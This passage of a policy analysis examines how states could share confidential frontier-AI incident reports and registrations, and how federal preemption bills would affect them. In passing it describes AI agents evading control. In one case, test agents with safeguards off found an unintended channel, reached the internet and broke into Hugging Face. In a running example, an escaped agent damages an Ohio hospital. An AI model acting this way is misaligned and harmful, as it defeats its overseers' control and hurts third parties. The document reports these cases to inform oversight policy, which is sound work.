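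Two reports would work better than one, if the legislatures are willing to amend their laws. Larkfield would send the four basic items within 72 hours and a fuller account of causes and repairs by the fifteenth day. Officials could then respond early, and engineers would still have time to find the cause. California would need to add the 72-hour notice. New York could probably require the follow-up by regulation, since its law expressly lets DIGIT consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information". Illinois would probably need to amend its statute.

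New York and Illinois could instead extend their deadlines to match California's. That would burden developers less, but regulators would lose the days when a warning is most useful. For instance, another company running agents with the same flaw might not be warned for two weeks.

### The system that finance regulators share

Nonbank financial companies such as mortgage lenders, money transmitters, consumer lenders and debt collectors already use a shared system, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), to apply for and renew state licences. A subsidiary of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' association, owns and runs it, so the states control the system through their association without needing a compact.

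A company enters its legal name, addresses, owners and executives once, and the system passes them to every state where the company applies. If the company replaces an executive, it updates one record. Each state can ask for more, such as a bond to protect customers, and each decides for itself whether to grant the licence.

Tennessee's money transmission law, also reproduced by Counsel Stack, is an example of how a state joins NMLS. It lets the state's commissioner require companies to send applications, reports and fees through the system. Companies pay the system's charges on top of what they owe the state. The commissioner keeps full authority to license companies and enforce the rules.

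Tennessee's law also lets the commissioner waive or change any of the chapter's requirements, or add new ones, as reasonably necessary to take part in NMLS. A similar power would let New York and Illinois agree on one renewal date for their disclosure statements without new legislation. But Tennessee's wording is too broad for frontier AI, and a court that took Colorado's view of delegation might strike it down. An AI law should let officials adjust only the form, the renewal date and the method of payment, and leave the definition of an incident to the legislature.

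NMLS opened in January 2008 with a handful of states. It spread quickly in the mortgage business partly because the SAFE Act, which Congress passed later that year, required individual loan officers to register through it. States chose on their own to use it for money transmitters and other businesses. A similar system for AI developers might grow more slowly without a federal law like the SAFE Act, but it would need far fewer states to be useful.

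Regulators use the State Examination System (SES), part of NMLS, to supervise companies after licensing them. An agency can send a company questions, reuse the plan of an earlier examination, or accept another agency's work instead of examining the company itself. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *State Examination System* lists 51 agencies that use it, from the District of Columbia and 47 states (all but Montana, Wisconsin and Wyoming).

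New York's Department of Financial Services, which includes DIGIT, already uses the system. California and Illinois participate through their financial regulators, which have no role in those states' AI laws. The emergency agencies that receive AI reports in those two states would have to join the system or rely on the financial regulators to forward reports to them.

Registration would fit NMLS well because a developer's disclosure statement resembles the company record it already keeps. Incident reports fit less well because they can be much more urgent than licence applications, for example when a model is still attacking a hospital. A shared system would need to alert an official in each state at any hour, as emergency agencies already do. SES's standard procedures also cover only mortgages, money services businesses and consumer finance, so regulators would have to write new ones for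 frontier AI.

### Narayan's proposal

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential frontier AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The obvious candidate is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), together with the State Examination System (SES).

He is particularly concerned about models that companies use before releasing them. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, reached the internet together and broke into the site. Other states would learn little about such a model in advance from public documents,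 but they might learn more from the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

New York's law supports the central claim. DIGIT may send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act does not define that phrase, but its ordinary meaning includes agencies in other states. One factor DIGIT may weigh is the need to coordinate "with other governmental agencies or other entities".

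A comparison with California strengthens this reading. New York copied much of SB 53 but replaced its closed list of recipients, which does not mention other states' regulators, with a broader phrase. It also extended the clause to internal-use summaries, which California's sharing clause leaves out. The best counterargument is that the next sentence exempts transmitted reports only from New York's own records law, which might suggest that the legislature was thinking of New York agencies. This argument seems too weak to override the clause's plain wording.

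But the other states could not share their reports in return. The Illinois General Assembly text allows officials to send incident reports to "appropriate State agencies", and in Illinois statutes a capitalized "State" normally means Illinois. Its sharing clause also omits internal-use summaries. New York could start a nationwide distribution list alone, but a two-way exchange would need legislation in at least California and Illinois.

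The platform's operator would also matter. The operator of NMLS belongs to an association of regulators, so it may not be a "governmental entity". DIGIT could probably hire it to store and deliver reports, as agencies hire other contractors, but the contract should forbid it to use the reports for anything else. Tennessee's law expressly authorizes agreements with the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, but the RAISE Act has no such provision.

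New York can share only what it receives, and a developer may not have to include an unreleased model in its New York summaries if nobody develops or operates the model in the state. Narayan's proposal would then miss some of the models that worry him most, unless the legislature broadened the territorial clause.

### What keeps a shared report confidential

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, under which anyone can ask to see government documents. They also try to exempt internal-use summaries, but New York's drafters seem to have cited the wrong section. The act exempts assessments sent under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, and other exemptions might cover the documents anyway, but the legislature should fix it before the first summaries arrive. Illinois has the longest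 list of exemptions, which also covers unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes that the state obtains.

These exemptions may not cover a copy that one state receives from another. California exempts a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services pursuant to this section". If New York forwarded its copy of Larkfield's report to California, that copy would not have been submitted under California's law. California would then hold two nearly identical documents, only one of them clearly exempt. Illinois's exemption for incident reports is safer because it covers any report submitted to its agency or Attorney General, but its exemption for summaries refers only to those its own act requires.

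The problem is worse in a state with no frontier AI law. If New York sent the hospital report to an agency in such a state and a newspaper there requested it, the agency would have to rely on a general exemption, perhaps for trade secrets or security plans. Larkfield's description of how the agent escaped might not qualify as either. The agency might then have to release the description even though New York treats the report as confidential, because New York's law does not control another state's records.

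A confidentiality agreement wouldn't be enough by itself either, since an agency generally cannot contract out of its state's records law. Each receiving state should pass an exemption such as this one:

> A report about a frontier model that this state receives in confidence from another state's agency is exempt from public disclosure. The receiving agency may share it only with officials who need it for oversight or emergency response and who must keep it confidential.

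Until a state has such a law, New York should send it a version that would do little harm if it became public.

Developers may redact the documents they publish, but none of the reporting provisions gives them a similar right for confidential incident reports. When officials in California and Illinois pass reports on, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas DIGIT in New York "may consider" them. DIGIT could promise in its rules to weigh these risks every time before passing on a report, which would reassure companies without delaying reports much. Larkfield can also protect itself by describing the failure without including code, passwords or instructions for repeating the attack.

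Public-records exemptions do not necessarily stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. A legal privilege, such as the one for confidential advice from a lawyer, may prevent disclosure. But a company often loses a privilege by showing the document to an outsider, and most federal courts have held that this includes showing it to a government agency. Larkfield would therefore hesitate to attach its lawyers' analysis to a report, even if the analysis explained the accident well.

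Under Tennessee's law, material that a company submits to NMLS keeps any confidentiality or privilege it already had, and regulators may share it without ending those protections. With some exceptions, private parties cannot subpoena protected material or use it as evidence. The federal SAFE Act has a similar clause, which matters because a Tennessee statute may not bind courts elsewhere.

Filing AI reports through the same system would probably not give them that protection. Tennessee's clause covers sharing among officials with authority over money transmission, and the federal one covers officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. California's emergency agency has no authority over any of these. New York's financial regulator does, but a report about an escaped model does not concern a mortgage or a money transfer. The platform could transmit the reports securely, but the states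 would need their own law to preserve privilege. The RAISE Act has no clause preserving privilege, and neither do the incident-reporting sections in California and Illinois.

A new clause should protect the documents a company sends to a regulator without shielding the facts in them. The injured patients in Ohio should still be able to question Larkfield's engineers and obtain its ordinary logs in a lawsuit. Otherwise, a company could keep damaging evidence out of court by sending it to a regulator.

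### One store or several

A shared system would attract thieves. Incident reports can describe how someone defeated a company's safeguards, and the quarterly summaries may reveal what unreleased models can do. A foreign government, a competitor or an investor could benefit from either. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, and stole unpublished financial results that traders used to make more than $4 million.

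But separate systems also have a security weakness. Every large developer must send much the same reports to all three states, so a thief who breaks into one state's system gets most of what the others hold. If each of the four receiving offices has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. A single store with the same level of security would have a 2% chance. Even if its prominence doubled that to 4%, it would still be safer than four stores.

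This advantage disappears if the states build a central store but also keep their own copies, because they would then have five places to protect. To avoid this, they would have to accept the central copy as the official one, which may require legislation. They would also need a backup, since a failure of the only system during an emergency would leave every regulator without the report.

California, New York and Illinois already receive the initial report, so sharing would mainly help them see each other's follow-up questions and the answers. If New York asks Larkfield why its monitoring took until Monday evening to raise an alarm, Illinois may never see the answer. A shared file of questions and answers would save Larkfield from repeating itself and make it easier to notice if it told the states different things. States outside the group would gain more, because without sharing they may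 receive nothing.

The states can choose how much to share for each kind of document.

| Method | What another state gets | Main drawback | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | The whole report immediately | The least careful recipient can expose everything | Incident reports among states with equal legal protection |
| Summary | The company, date, type of incident and any continuing danger | It may omit the detail that reveals a common cause | Early warnings to states with weaker protection |
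| Access on request | The document on a secure screen, after an official gives a reason | It takes time, and officials have to know that the document exists | Internal-use assessments |

SES currently offers automatic approval for detailed access to other agencies' examinations. This is convenient for examiners who review many lenders, but it is the wrong default for documents about unreleased models. A system for AI developers' reports should require approval for each official, record who opened which documents, and list the available documents so that other states know what they can request.

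Removing a company's name from a summary would do little to hide its identity when only about ten developers are large enough to register. Anyone who followed the news could soon identify Larkfield from a note that an agent had damaged an Ohio hospital. Even an anonymous summary should therefore leave out technical details.

In the hospital accident, Larkfield's three regulators would get the full report by noon on Friday. DIGIT could immediately send Ohio's health officials a summary listing which systems to disconnect and whom to call at Larkfield. If they needed more, an Ohio official could read the report on screen without taking a copy. Some states' records laws may cover documents that officials only view, so DIGIT should get Ohio's legal advice before showing the report to an Ohio official.

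## What Congress and the President can block or support

All of these filing arrangements depend on state law, which Congress can override. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over any conflicting state rule, an effect known as preemption. Sometimes Congress specifies which state rules it preempts. Otherwise, a court may infer preemption because a company cannot obey both laws, because the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose, or because federal regulation leaves the states no room to regulate.

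Unless Congress has consented to a compact, federal law can preempt it like any other state law, even though it binds its members as a contract. If California, New York and Illinois set up a common filing system and Congress then barred states from collecting incident reports, the system would have to stop collecting them, whatever the three states had promised each other.

The President cannot preempt state law just by signing an executive order. Such an order directs how federal agencies use powers they already have under the Constitution or a statute. An agency's regulation can preempt state law only where Congress has given the agency authority, and Congress does not appear to have given any agency authority over frontier developers' safety filings.

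### The executive order of December 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme left over after a state has paid to build networks.

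The funding threat has a weak legal basis. Conditions on federal grants have to come from Congress, and states must be able to understand them when they accept the money. Congress created the programme in 2021 to extend broadband, so a state could argue that a later condition about AI safety has no basis in the statute. But a state that has to sue would get its money late, and some legislators would rather drop a bill than risk the delay.

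In the known lawsuits, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a different kind of law that regulated AI used in decisions about people. Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's preemption fights mentions no suit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. The review would probably have mentioned any federal case against California's law, which has been in force for eleven months.

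If the three states formed a compact, the task force could also argue that they needed Congress's consent. A compact that covers only filing should survive that challenge, but defending it might cost the states more than running the shared website.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets existing law and does not bind courts. The theory also applies poorly to frontier laws, because the commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices and a confidential report to a state office is unlikely to deceive a consumer.

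Informal pressure has had more visible results. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat and plans to bring the bill back.

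### What the two House texts would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote both of the main House texts. They released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would stop states from adopting, keeping or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies offer and use models after deployment. The ban would last three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's own transparency and audit requirements would expire at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

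The second text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Fiefia objected at a panel on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was criticizing the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit appears only in the June draft. His objection applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's ban, which has no end date.

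The table gives the likely fate of each state duty. Neither text mentions state fees or compacts.

| State duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Federal duty under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Falls as a condition of developing a model, but might survive as a condition of offering one | Probably falls | Yearly disclosure statement to the Commerce Department |
| Frameworks and transparency reports | Frameworks probably fall; reports on released models might survive | Fall | Much the same documents |
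| Incident reports | Probably fall, at least for incidents during development | Fall | Report within 72 hours |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Probably fall | Fall | Summary every three months |
| Independent audits | Probably fall | Fall | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |
| Fees | Survive only for work the state may still do | Same | Fee covering the cost of registration |
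| Compact | Survives only for duties its members may still impose | Same | None |

Of the state requirements, registration is the one on which the FRONTIER Act's effect is least certain. Under its heading on outside audits, the bill lists registration with certification, accreditation and "other approval" that a state might demand before a company trains or releases a model. New York could argue that the ban does not cover its registration requirement, because the regulator approves nothing and a list of owners has little to do with reducing catastrophic risk. But the bill names registration and creates a federal version with the same ownership thresholds and three contacts, so a court would more likely conclude that Congress meant to replace New York's.

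The word "new" could cause more trouble, because a state could argue that an obligation dating from 2025 is not new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the ban on enforcing state requirements also suggests that it covers existing ones. If a court nonetheless accepted the state's argument, California, New York and Illinois could keep their duties and probably combine them in a compact, since a common form adds no obligation. The compact could never grow beyond those founders, however, because the duties of a later state such as Michigan would be new.

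### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would bar states from imposing these obligations on any AI developer, but it would regulate only those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties would apply only to a developer that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If Larkfield had spent $900 million, it would not have to register, hire an auditor or send quarterly summaries to the federal government, and no state could require it to. Unlike the state laws, however, this test covers laboratories that spend heavily but sell little.

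The ban would also start before most of the federal duties. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the states would have to stop enforcing their laws that day, because the bill sets no later date for preemption. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and registration, frameworks and audits would not begin until March 2028.

Larkfield's hospital accident of June 2027 would fall in the gap between the end of the state duties and the start of the federal ones. If patients were still in danger, the company would have to warn a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, but it might not have to file a full report with anyone. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

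### What states would still have

States would keep a role in enforcement. Any state attorney general, even in a state with no frontier AI law, could opt in to receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries. This would spread information to more states than New York's sharing power likely will. Attorneys general who opted in could also sue for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, although a later federal suit over the same violation would pause theirs.

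The bill would send incident reports to state attorneys general, but New York's expertise is in its DIGIT office and California's incident reports go to its emergency office. The bill exempts the licensed verifiers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports, and it does not address state records laws. An attorney general's copy would therefore raise the same confidentiality problem as one that New York forwarded.

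A compact could also use the bill's exception for state purchasing, which would still let each state decide what it demands from companies that sell AI to its own agencies. California, New York and Illinois could agree to buy models only from developers that file a common safety statement. Larkfield could avoid it by not selling to state governments, so the requirement would be weaker than a legal duty. The clause also leaves the states' whistleblower rules in place.

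California's proposed power to order an emergency shutdown might survive as well, because it involves no disclosure, audit or report. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using that power, but this limit would not apply to states. A court could still find a conflict if California shut down a model that the Secretary had decided to leave running.

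### Trahan's revision

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill replaces the ban with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the bill does and override weaker ones. As of 29 November, she had not released the full text.

Someone would have to decide which laws were more protective, and the answer could differ for each duty. New York requires developers to renew their registrations every two years, which looks weaker than the introduced bill's yearly renewal and might be preempted. Illinois's yearly renewal is no stronger than the bill's. New York's requirement that developers describe their safeguards "in detail" might be more protective, or it might be the same requirement in different words.

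A compact would be more useful under a federal floor than under the introduced bill. The three states could agree on one set of stricter requirements and defend it once, whereas three separate supplements would each have to be compared with federal law. Congress should also name an official to make the comparison in advance, so that Larkfield doesn't have to guess which law applies before its 72-hour deadline.

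### Where the bills stand

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), most of the June draft became eleven separate bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

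Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan instead spent November rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Democratic control makes a complete ban on state frontier AI rules less likely.

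Congress may not pass a federal floor, meaning a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a floor would be hard to describe that way. Congress will most likely pass nothing in the first half of 2027, so the state laws would stay in force.

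The elections may matter more in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. If some of these states pass frontier AI laws, an AI compact will have more than the three possible members it has now.

### One federal regime or several state ones

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in every state. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

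This figure is of little use for judging frontier filings because it covers state AI laws of every kind, and only a few of them apply to frontier developers. The association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Three nearly identical incident reports from one of about ten companies will not noticeably slow the country's use of AI. Schruers also worries about the cost to small businesses, but the registration and audit duties exempt any developer with revenue of $500 million or less.

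A better argument for federal control is that an escaped model would not stay within one state. One national office could receive every report, compare it with classified intelligence and act across the country. It would also need only one team of specialists, who are scarce. The FRONTIER Act would require more than state laws do in some respects, since it would count the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but he too would make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

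The first argument for state action is that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws and Congress has not. Much of the FRONTIER Act comes from those laws, including New York's ownership thresholds and many of Illinois's audit rules, so states have in effect been writing and testing drafts for Congress. It would be premature to repeal the state laws before the federal version has worked in practice.

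States can also act if a federal agency loses interest in regulating. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who receives reports and writes the rules would be an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce. A president who thought safety rules were holding back the industry could have the Secretary appoint someone who agreed. State attorneys general who had opted in could still sue, but they could not write stricter rules.

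Some opponents also worry about how courts would apply a preemption clause. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would "weaponize" the draft's preemption clause to strike down state measures. The draft's wording increases that risk, because many laws on chatbots or hiring tools affect both how a company builds a model and how people use it. The FRONTIER Act's three subject areas are easier to apply. Its savings clause protects state rules on harm to minors outright. It protects rules on how people use or deploy AI, including those in consumer protection and civil rights law, only if they impose no substantive duties on developers about training or releasing models.

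Under the National Governors Association's principles of 22 November, the federal government would handle national and international risks, and states would protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). The governors want federal and state rules to avoid duplication and not favour large companies over small ones. They also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and compulsory reporting of serious incidents.

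Under this division, catastrophic risk from frontier models is mainly a federal responsibility, which weakens the long-term case for a compact on the subject. But the National Governors Association's release, *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), describes the principles as a way to promote consistency between state frameworks, and the governors warned Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. A common filing system would promote that consistency until a federal regime exists.

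For incident reports, a single federal office would probably work better permanently, provided that states receive copies and can sue. Preemption should come only after that office is working. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any remaining direct conflicts. That would give companies less certainty than a complete ban on state laws, but it would remove Congress's incentive to pass a weak law mainly to get rid of stronger state ones.

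### Consent and money

Congress could also help states run their own system. The simplest way is to consent in advance to a compact on frontier AI filings, as it did for agreements on crime in 1934. Consent would settle any claim that the compact lacked required approval. It would also turn the compact into federal law, which would answer the objection to delegated power that defeated the insurance commission in Colorado and make dormant Commerce Clause challenges much harder to win. The President could not revoke that consent by executive order.

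Congress could later remove the protection, because when two federal statutes conflict irreconcilably, the later one normally prevails. If Congress consented to a compact in 2027 and banned state incident reporting in 2029, the compact's members could no longer require incident reports unless the later act made an exception. If Congress put a consent clause and a ban in the same act, it would need to specify which one controlled.

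Congress can also support states with grants. The Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway funds to encourage a drinking age of 21 in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), but in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it stopped Congress from threatening all of a state's existing Medicaid money. A grant for frontier AI oversight would raise no such problem, because the sums are small. New York budgeted $10.4 million to implement its law, so Congress could give ten states the same amount each for $104 million. In return, it could require them to use the common form and protect each other's reports. The executive order, by contrast, threatened a broadband grant to discourage state AI laws.

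### Lessons from trucks and mortgages

Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law. The Supreme Court said so in *New York v. United States* (1992) and again in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). But two older statutes brought nearly every state into a shared system by creating consequences for states that stayed out.

The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 spread the truck registration and fuel tax agreements without requiring states to join. After September 1996, a state outside the registration agreement could not restrict a truck registered in a member state for lacking local registration. A state could enforce fuel tax reporting only if its rules conformed to the fuel tax agreement. A state that stayed out would have lost control over out-of-state trucks, and all 48 contiguous states joined.

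In the SAFE Act of 2008, Congress required mortgage loan officers to register through NMLS and set minimum standards for licensing them. Each state had a year to pass a law that met those standards, or two years if its legislature met every other year. As a backstop, the federal housing department would license loan officers in any state that did not act. State regulators drafted a model law that met the federal standards, and every state passed its own version.

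| | 1991 transport act | 2008 SAFE Act | What an AI statute would need to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared system | Two existing truck agreements | A licensing website that opened that January | Which form or agreement counts, since none exists yet |
| Time to comply | Nearly five years | One or two years | Perhaps two years after the system opens |
| A state that stayed out | Lost power over trucks registered elsewhere | Would have had federal licensing | Loses the power to demand separate filings |
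| What states kept | Their own fee and tax rates | The right to set stricter standards | Their own fees, penalties and additional questions |
| Confidentiality | Not a central issue | Protection for records that regulators share | Protection for every state's copy, including in lawsuits |

A federal backstop would have a broader effect for frontier AI than for loan officers. Loan officers mostly work locally, so if the federal government had licensed them in one state, the other 49 would still have licensed their own. Larkfield and its competitors operate everywhere. If Congress told the Commerce Department to collect reports on behalf of a single state with no law, the department would receive the same reports from the same ten companies as a national regulator would. The backstop would therefore be a federal regime in practice.

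The 1991 method suits a multistate system better, because it leaves alone any state that doesn't want to regulate frontier developers. Combined with consent, it might read:

> Congress consents to agreements among two or more states to collect registrations and safety reports from frontier developers through a common system and to share the system's cost. Beginning two years after such a system opens, a state may enforce its own registration or reporting requirement only if it accepts filings made through the system. No other provision of this Act preempts a requirement that a state administers in this way.

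California could object that this wording lets New York and Illinois design a form and impose it on everyone else. Congress should therefore require the system to admit any state on equal terms and let states add a short supplement. Companies would complain, correctly, that the clause combines the paperwork but leaves three definitions of an incident. Congress could add a common definition and the 72-hour deadline, or leave the states to agree on them.

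Congress expanded both the truck agreements and the mortgage system after states had built them. The truck agreements had been running for years before Congress acted in 1991, and the mortgage system had been open for about six months when the SAFE Act passed. No such system exists for frontier AI, but New York and Illinois could start one for registration without federal action, which Congress could then extend.
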